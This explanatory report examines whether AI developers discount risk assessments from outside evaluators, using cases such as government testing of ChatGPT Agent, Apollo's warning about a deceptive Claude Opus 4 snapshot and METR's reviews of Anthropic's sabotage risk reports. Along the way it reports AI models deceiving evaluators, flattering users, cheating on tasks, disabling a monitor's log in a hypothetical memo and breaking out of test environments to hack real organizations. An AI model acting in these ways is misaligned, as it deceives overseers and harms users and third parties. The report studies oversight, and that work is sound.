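# Do organizations discount AI risk assessments they did not produce themselves?

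## Who assesses AI risk, and what discounting would mean

An AI risk assessment is a study of the harm an AI model could do and how well its safeguards would hold. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, assess their own models. They also receive assessments from outsiders: nonprofit groups, government institutes, auditors, critics and people hired to attack the models. An internal assessment is one written by staff of the organization that will act on it. Any other assessment is external.

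The developer usually decides how to respond to a risk assessment, whoever wrote it. Its managers can release the model, hold it back, add a safeguard or do nothing, so the value of outside assessment depends a good deal on how they treat findings that somebody else produced. They may give a finding too little weight because it comes from outside. But managers can also have good reasons to trust an outside report less, and they can ignore a report for bad reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

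### The assessors

A developer's own safety staff do most of the work of assessing its models' risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage process that internal teams carry out. They first ask whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on how this work is divided, found "no substitute" for internal staff, because they know the model's design and have deeper access than an API allows. (An API is the channel through which outside software sends a model text and gets answers back.) Internal staff report their findings to managers, and the developer publishes some of them in the system card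 that accompanies a new model and in the risk report, its written argument about how much risk its models pose.

In the Forum's scheme, outsiders complement the developer's internal process rather than replace it. They can check the internal work, test the same claims by other methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. The people who receive an outside result will therefore often already have an estimate of their own.

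A few specialist evaluators have closer access to AI systems than other outsiders do. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents could do without human permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it used models and information shared by several developers to assess whether the agents working inside those companies could start running on their own without anyone knowing. Apollo Research looks for deception, and its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Most evaluators had only the same access as the public when Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in January for *Frontier AI Auditing*. A few now have much more. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These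 groups share their findings with the developer and then with the public, on terms the two sides agree, which can limit what the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

Government institutes test models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has looked at chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, describes tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Experts investigate surprising results manually, which can take several weeks. The developer gets feedback, and ministers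 get an idea of what to expect. At the time, the institute did not think the science was good enough to certify any system as safe.

Its American counterpart is harder to follow. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center, known until recently as CAISI and now as CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The government settled on voluntary hacking tests in August, but the official cited in Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) gave no details of how the results would be released. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the testing framework was still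 unpublished. The public now has little chance of seeing how an American government finding affects a company's plans.

Auditors examine the company as well as the model, comparing the company's records, practices and claims with some standard. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the board and executives get the full report, while the public may get a shortened one. Laws are beginning to require audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. A red team has the narrower job of finding faults by attacking or misusing the system, for instance by wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation. Red teams test a model with its safeguards in place and report what they find to the people who maintain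 those safeguards.

Whether assessors are paid does not clearly separate these groups. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

Finally, some critics work without the developer's invitation, including academics who test the public product, hobbyists and campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, sent developers a questionnaire about their safety practices, including which outsiders had tested their models. OpenAI's list included the British and American institutes, METR and Apollo Research. These critics see what a company publishes, what its product does and the answers it chooses to give. Their findings go to the press and the public, and the developer has no obligation to read them.

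*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how developers should disclose or act on outside results, even those from assessors they invited.

### One memo, three ways to discount it

*Source discounting* means giving one finding less weight than another of equal quality because of who produced it. Suppose a developer's release committee is about to approve a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own. The committee receives a memo reporting that in 14 of 200 test runs, the agent switched off the log that its monitor reads and then left this out of its account of the work. The memo could come from the company's safety team, or an outside evaluator could have written an identical one after running the same tests with the same access. The committee is source discounting if it would delay the release for the internal memo but not for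 the external one.

Now suppose the outsiders had five days and only the public API, and had to build their own imitation of the company's logging system. Perhaps the log was easier to switch off in the imitation. The committee should trust this memo less. *Justified discounting* means giving a finding less weight because its author had less access, time or skill. The worry about skill is a real one among specialists. In the expert survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), most respondents liked the idea of outsiders assessing a developer's tests, but several doubted that outside firms had the expertise, above all on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. (That is what experts said about outsiders in general. How any of them would treat an actual memo is a separate matter.)

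Or suppose that a large customer expects the agent on Monday. The committee finds reasons to doubt the memo, and would have done so even if its own team had signed it. This is *motivated discounting*, giving a finding less weight because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. It affects insiders too. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

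An example shows how alike the three can look. Suppose the committee initially puts the chance that the agent would tamper with its log in ordinary use at 10%. A good test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the fault is real and 10% of the time if it is not. An alarm is therefore eight times as likely with the fault as without it, so if the test raises one, the odds go from 1:9 to 8:9 and the committee's estimate should rise to about 47%. A weaker test, which catches 60% of real faults and gives a false alarm 20% of the time, only triples the odds, so an alarm should raise the estimate to 25%.

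So a committee that has only the weaker test and believes 25% has reasoned correctly. A committee that has the good test but believes 25%, either because outsiders ran the test or because of Monday's customer, is wrong by 22 percentage points. If all three committees release the agent on schedule, an observer sees the same decision each time and may hear the same explanation, since a careful manager, a prejudiced one and a self-interested one would each say "They didn't have the full context."

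What separates them is how the committee would respond if something about the memo changed.

| Change to the outside memo | Source discounting | Justified discounting | Motivated discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff sign it; access, time and skill stay as they were | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| The outsiders get the access, time and skill of internal staff | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
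| The result is reassuring instead of alarming | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

Real committees can do all three at once. A manager who wants to protect a launch has a strong incentive to use the outsiders' lack of access as an excuse to discount their assessment, and the excuse may be partly true.

### Four levels of uptake

Uptake is what an organization does with a finding, and it has four levels. At the first level, somebody reads the finding. At the second, a document changes; for example, the risk report gains a paragraph about the log. At the third, somebody fixes the fault, so that the agent can no longer switch off the log. At the fourth, a decision changes; for example, the committee delays the release.

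OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, is a good example of a company using outside advice. OpenAI had tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could train the model to do, and it asked outside assessors to review its method. Their comments changed both the final testing procedure and the documentation. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. The episode does not show whether any recommendation could have stopped the release.

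A company may respond to an outside finding at one level and not at another, mainly because the levels demand different amounts of time and money. Adding a paragraph takes an afternoon, a repair may take engineers a week, and a delay can cost the company revenue and lose it a lead over competitors. A company might eagerly take up outside findings whenever that is easy and never when it is hard, and a count of edited documents would not reveal this. Different people also act at each level. An engineer can repair the log before any manager has heard of the problem, and a committee can postpone a launch because of a headline, without anyone on it having opened the report.

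An unchanged decision is especially hard to interpret. If the engineers have repaired the log, releasing the agent on time may be the right response to the memo. If they have not, the committee may have discounted the memo in any of the three ways, or it may have taken the memo seriously and judged the risk tolerable.

An organization can act on most outside assessments and still discount them because of their source. For example, a developer that fixes 70% of the faults outsiders report may be discounting those reports if it fixes 95% of the equally serious faults its own staff report.

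### Evidence that could settle the question

The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that varies only the source. Researchers would write one memo, attribute half the copies to the internal team and half to an outside evaluator, and randomly assign them to people who make or advise on release decisions. Every copy would state the same access, time and qualifications, so differences in these could not justify discounting. Under each name, half the memos would report reassuring results and half unwelcome ones, to show whether the effect of the source depends on the results. Each reader would then estimate the risk and recommend an action.

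No known study has done this inside an AI developer. *RiskLens* (2026) used a partly similar design. Its 21 participants, all with recent hands-on AI experience, diagrammed how they would assess a product's risks, looked through records of past AI incidents, and could then revise their diagrams. This design can show whether outside material changes people's assessments. But no group got the same material under an insider's name, and the participants were recruited through social media and university networks.

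Running the proper experiment would be awkward, though not impossible. By the usual calculation, detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) four times out of five takes about 64 people in each group. A release committee has only a handful, so researchers would have to recruit across departments or companies. Reviewers could also spoil the trial by comparing their memos. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of AI tools, warns about this kind of leakage within teams. An exercise on paper would also probably understate motivated discounting, because no customer would be waiting for the release.

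The next best method is for a developer to compare faults reported by its own staff with faults of similar severity reported by outsiders, looking at how many it fixed and how fast. This would measure responses to real faults with real consequences. The faults may be hard to match, since outsiders may find unusual cases that internal tests missed, or may describe a fault less usefully because they cannot see the code. The larger obstacle is that the records are private. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting on outside assessments sparse and inconsistent, with some evaluators unnamed. Internal warnings that had no effect are even less likely to be made public, and without them there is no baseline for comparison.

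Drafts from before and after a review are easier to find. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and one it received on March 3. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on the risks of AI that automates research. Comparisons like these let readers date a change and link it to particular objections, which most of the public record does not. But they still show only how documents changed. They also lack a control, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have accepted the same objections faster, or at all, from its own staff.

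## What AI developers do with faults that outsiders find

A finding that names a specific fault is the easiest to follow up. If an outsider shows that a safeguard fails, the developer can repeat the test, repair the safeguard and test again. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are harder to follow up because they mostly concern the strength of an argument. Some other industries track what became of each official safety recommendation, but no AI developer is known to publish a similar record for faults that outsiders report. The available evidence is a set of individual cases, most of which became public because the developer chose to describe them or because something went badly wrong.

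### Weaknesses that government testers found in 2025

The quickest repair followed a report from CAISI, as the American government's testing center was then called. In July 2025, CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's team first thought the weaknesses were useless to attackers, but with more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The team reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

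The extra work probably mattered because a working attack left little to argue about. OpenAI could reasonably have given low priority to two weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute attacked the safeguards again after each round of fixes. By the end it judged them substantially stronger, because a broadly effective attack took sophisticated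 methods and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both governments. Their testers found weaknesses in the classifiers that guard its models, some before deployment and some after. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some weaknesses individually. After one discovery, it restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack, which must have taken far more work than a patch. It was still using the most recent attack to improve its defenses when it published the account. The company did not report how long the repairs took.

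These cases are encouraging, but the companies picked them. Both published their accounts on September 12, 2025, and neither said how many reports led to nothing. OpenAI gave a repair time for the two weaknesses CAISI found but none for the British reports. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute added no separate record. Both welcomed the improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts. Private assessors may have trouble supplying the missing information, because the contract excerpts OpenAI has released require an assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing. The public is therefore probably more likely to hear about a fault once OpenAI has repaired it.

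### Apollo's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

Outsiders rarely tell a developer in public not to deploy a model. Apollo Research did so after Anthropic hired it to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through development. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept it up when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally."

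Anthropic published this advice in the system card of May 2025 and released a later version of the model. It accepted most of the finding. Its own staff had seen much the same behavior, and it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, "highly concerning." It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful standing instructions, a defect it had not yet corrected. Several more rounds of training largely fixed that defect, partly by restoring a dataset that somebody had accidentally left out. Anthropic also questioned how far Apollo's results applied to ordinary use, since most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some featured companies with names like "SocialMedia Co."

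So far Anthropic seems to have taken Apollo's objection seriously, but its check on the repair was weak. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well be correct, but rerunning Apollo's tests was the obvious way to learn whether Apollo's objection still stood.

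The case is also a poor test of whether developers discount outside assessments, because Anthropic and Apollo had found the same problem. Anthropic might have retrained the model without hearing from Apollo. A better test would be a case where outsiders reported a problem and the company's own tests had found none.

Later arrangements partly close the gap. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic early summaries of their findings, which the company compared with its own results on both the snapshots and the final version. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 and the versions it was considering for launch. But those assessors finished after OpenAI had already deployed the model widely among its own staff, so any advice like Apollo's against internal use would have come too late. At Google DeepMind, outside testers hand over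 their data and analyses, and the company's experts then rate the severity of each harm and write the report. Any of the three kinds of discounting could occur in the severity rating without the public seeing it.

### Reports that fared worse in 2026

Some independent security researchers who found flaws at OpenAI in 2026 fared worse than CAISI. The company at first dismissed their reports, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), though it says it acts promptly on reported issues. Some of the flaws let the researchers read employees' internal messages. Others would have exposed the company's code and users' chats, according to Business Standard's copy of the same article.

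Under its stated policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge each such report within three business days, and it asks the finder to keep the fault confidential while it works on a fix. Unlike CAISI, which was an invited partner, these researchers were working on their own. Some initial suspicion of strangers is reasonable. Anthropic describes public bug bounties, which pay anybody who reports a fault, as a source of "high-volume, diverse" reports, and the people who sort them cannot treat every one as an emergency. That suspicion should disappear once someone demonstrates that they can read the staff's messages.

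OpenAI raised its bounties in November, about five weeks after the article appeared (Hale, 2026, *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*). Bad publicity may have contributed, as may the growing fear of attacks that use AI.

In another episode, four developers received nearly the same outside finding. Irregular, a firm that tests how well models can hack, ran exercises in May 2026 that mistakenly gave models access to the real internet. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that all the breaches came from one issue and that it told the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI dates its notice to July 29. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on July 30, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity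 evaluations* (2026) explains that it had found them in a review of its own test transcripts. Meta followed on August 5, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed its case only in mid-September.

The fault was in Irregular's test setup, so Irregular was responsible for fixing it, and its spokesperson told reporters that it had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The developers differed in how soon they told the public. Anthropic was among the fastest to disclose, which could be because it found its incidents itself. It could also be because OpenAI had announced a different breakout on July 21, which gave every developer a reason in late July to search its records and disclose bad news early. Google's delay could reflect a low opinion of an outsider's report, a slow investigation or a wish to avoid headlines.

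The episode also shows how easily such cases stay hidden. At least one other client of Irregular had the same problem, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm declined in early August to say whether any did.

### Warnings from a developer's own staff

Developers sometimes override warnings from their own testers too, which suggests that outside findings may not fail simply because they come from outside. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users seemed to like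 the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The testers' warning was vague. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. A careful manager would have given such an impression less weight than a measured result.

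The trial result was very weak evidence because the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like being flattered. A sycophantic model would probably have passed at least as easily as a sound one, so a pass was no reason to set the testers' doubts aside. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees told reporters that no new security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software, and other targets. OpenAI's staff learned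 of one breakout only when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

This resembles motivated discounting more than the GPT-4o case does. By this account, the executives cited the schedule in response and neither disputed the warning nor asked for better evidence.

OpenAI staff complained to senior leaders and the board about the company's protection of its own secrets even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to five people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They worked inside the company, so lack of access is a poor explanation for their failure to persuade it.

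These cases do not show that outsiders do better than insiders at getting faults fixed. The outside cases come largely from company posts about successful repairs, while the inside cases come largely from news stories about disasters. Employees have little reason to tell a reporter about a fault that was fixed within days of their reporting it.

### Two older audits

Unlike the recent cases, research on facial analysis allows a comparison between companies that outsiders had publicly named and companies they had not. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial products guessed the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from their photographs. They named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, whose products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019),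 adding Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were added in the second audit, had error rates in 2018 close to those of the three named companies before their updates. This is decent evidence that a public audit speeds up repairs, although nobody measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so it doesn't show how much the products improved on other faces.

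Amazon disputed the result, objecting that the auditors had used an outdated version of its product and had tested gender classification instead of face matching, the function that worried people about police use. The first objection is fair if true. Amazon then tested face matching itself and reported no false matches at its recommended settings, but that test could not refute the audit's claim about gender classification. In August 2019 Amazon announced better gender classification. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, it suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. Because of the protests, it is hard to know how much the audit contributed to the suspension.

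A medical case moved more slowly. Epic, which sells hospital records software, also supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a 63% chance. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was right.

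Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. This was a partly valid reason to discount the study, since a model can perform differently from one hospital to the next. But in October 2022, about sixteen months after the study, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Epic had also changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which mostly reflects what doctors already suspect. The last two changes went well beyond local tuning, which suggests that the researchers had been right about more than Epic first conceded.

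### What gets a fault fixed

Perhaps developers fix faults that are easy to reproduce or repair, or already public, and care little about who found them. Sorting the cases by these factors can show how well this holds.

| Fault | Reported by | Repeatable test | Public before the developer acted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent weaknesses | Invited outsiders | Yes | No | Fixed in one business day |
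| Anthropic's classifiers | Invited outsiders | Yes | No sign of it | Patches and one redesign |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Insiders and invited outsiders | Yes | No | Retrained, but Apollo's tests not repeated |
| OpenAI's exposed messages | Uninvited outsiders | Yes | No | Dismissed at first |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, before launch | Insiders | No | No | Launched |
| Poor monitoring of OpenAI's tests | Insiders | No | No | No change at the time |
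| Gender classification | Uninvited outsiders | Yes | Yes | New versions within seven months from the companies first named |
| Epic's sepsis model | Uninvited outsiders | Yes | Yes | Disputed, later overhauled |

Publicity is not necessary to get a fault fixed, since governments found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and the companies repaired them before most people had heard of them. Publicity may matter most for uninvited outsiders, who have few other ways to put pressure on a company. Epic's case suggests that it does not guarantee a quick fix.

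Whether there was a repeatable test better explains which faults developers repaired. Every repair in the table followed such a test, and the two warnings that had no effect at the time lacked one. The exception is the group of researchers whose reports OpenAI dismissed at first. Developers may also find repairs easier to describe when there is a test.

Anthropic was willing to spend engineers' time rebuilding a safeguard, so the need for extensive engineering work does not always stop a developer from acting on an outside finding. However, none of these cases shows a developer postponing a launch because of a fault that only outsiders had found. When OpenAI's own staff raised doubts that might have delayed a release, the release went ahead. A bias against outsiders would not explain that decision, but a strong commitment to the schedule would, and it would also make a developer less likely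 to delay a launch over an outside finding.

Who found a fault may still affect how quickly it is repaired, but the important distinction may not be between staff and outsiders. The government testers who got quick repairs were outsiders, but they had been invited and had deep access and regular meetings. No case separates the effects of these advantages. A developer comparing its repair times for equally serious faults would therefore learn more by separating reports from staff, invited testers and uninvited outsiders, rather than treating all outsiders alike.

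## What happens when an outside reviewer disputes a developer's risk conclusion

A dispute over a risk conclusion is harder to settle than one over whether a safeguard can be broken. If a reviewer thinks the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, the developer can reply that it weighs the evidence differently, and there may be no test that would prove either side wrong. A developer inclined to discount outsiders can therefore do so much more easily.

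METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of disputes between a developer and an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave METR drafts, METR listed its objections, Anthropic revised the text, and METR recorded which objections it then dropped. METR calls its objections "issues" and grades them by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue raises real doubt about some claim in the report but doesn't overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn the main conclusion. METR graded no issue as critical in the three reviews that allow a comparison between drafts.

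### How much the reports changed

The first report concerned sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received a draft in August 2025 and the final version in late October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version of the review. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic must have settled more than 11 of the earlier 23.

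The second report made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) separately reviewed the draft of February 11, 2026, and found 8 significant and 15 minor issues. METR sent Anthropic its objections on February 25 and received a revised report six days later. In response, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

The third case is a section of a broader report, also dated February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* dropped one significant and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to make changes it had promised but not yet made.

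| Anthropic report | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | METR's view of the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Low |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Very low, but the report did not establish it |

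Anthropic clearly read the reviews and changed its documents because of them, but it settled only a quarter of the significant issues in the second case and a fifth in the third. Whether that is a poor record depends on how it treats objections from its own staff. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed both sabotage reports at the same time as METR, which should allow an unusually good comparison. METR saw drafts of the internal reviews, but neither organization has published how many of the team's objections Anthropic settled. No other developer has published before-and-after reviews like these, so the table may reflect habits peculiar to Anthropic.

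### What Anthropic fixed and what it left

Most of the objections Anthropic settled were about gaps or overstatements in the text. In two of the minor issues it dropped in March 2026, for instance, METR had asked only for the reasoning behind a single sentence. In another, it had asked Anthropic to separate two claims that Anthropic had combined.

METR raised two significant issues. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals mainly by discussing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR replied that such goals might also arise at other stages. It also asked for a clearer, preferably testable, statement of the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. After the revision, METR dropped both objections and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training.

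METR's main remaining objection concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations Anthropic uses to look for harmful goals in its models. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so a model that behaves well in an obviously artificial scenario may not behave well elsewhere. METR raised this as a significant issue in October 2025, and by March 2026 it was METR's primary disagreement with the new report. METR also pointed to cheating it had caught while measuring how long a task each model could complete. It found cheating in 19 runs of Opus 4.6 and five of Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way. It suspected that other misbehavior had gone unnoticed.

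Much of this pattern comes from how much work each objection takes to address. Anthropic could answer an objection to its wording within six days, but finding out how evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior takes new experiments and may be difficult even with plenty of time. If Anthropic just thought little of METR's opinion, it would probably have ignored the easy objections too.

By March, Anthropic had not resolved one of METR's significant objections, although doing so would have taken only a sentence or two. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since a rival might have weaker safeguards. The 2025 report had included this condition. METR's review does not give Anthropic's reason for leaving it out. Anthropic may have thought the condition unnecessary, or it may no longer have been confident that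 the condition held.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's other lasting objection was to a staff survey. Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's researchers, but the model had already reached the top of most tests of this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, asking them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

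At first, three of the 16 said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR found that Anthropic's account was not quite accurate. One of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 people thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, some of them only after a follow-up, and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest," which Anthropic had left out of its description of the question. These were the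 two issues METR dropped.

The remaining objections were to the survey itself. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance," so the result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 2% or at 45%. Such a result cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. METR also doubted that people can judge well how much AI helps them, because its own experiments had found programmers poor at this.

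The small sample was also a problem, though a lesser one. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and none had thought the model could do the job, as many as 17% of all its staff could still have thought it could, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The wording may have pushed answers downward too. The survey's title included the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic followed up only when an answer implied higher risk, so an employee who misread the question and understated the risk would have had no chance to correct the mistake.

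Checking unwelcome answers more carefully than welcome ones is typical of motivated discounting, though here the extra scrutiny fell on insiders. There is also an innocent explanation, since it is natural to ask people why they disagree with most of their colleagues. METR read summaries of the five conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But employees may find it harder to defend an alarming answer to the people running the survey than to tick a box.

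METR suggested a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. These changes are inexpensive, and a new survey of this size should not take long. METR first criticized the follow-ups in February. As of late April, Anthropic planned to correct the description of the survey but not to replace the survey itself.

### Facts that came out because METR asked

METR sometimes accomplished more by asking questions than by objecting. During the first review, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic reads this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes a less reliable guide if training rewards or punishes what the model writes there. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked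 again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

Similarly, in August 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins from Irregular's hacking tests, its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that their own search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no further incidents as serious.

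Anthropic did not have to rely on METR's judgment in either case, because its own staff found the facts and METR only gave them a reason to look. A developer that privately thinks little of outsiders' judgment could still benefit from outside review if it answers the reviewer's questions honestly. METR tried to check the honesty of Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

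METR also changed its mind after asking questions. It downgraded one issue in the Opus 4.6 report from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more about how it scans its training tasks for bad incentives, and it withdrew a few others after similar exchanges. These objections came partly from a lack of information, so Anthropic would have been justified in giving them less weight than objections from an informed colleague.

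Extra information did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

### Agreement reached after release

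METR agreed each time that the overall risk was low, so these reviews cannot show what Anthropic would do if METR told it that a model was too dangerous to use. METR based that agreement partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

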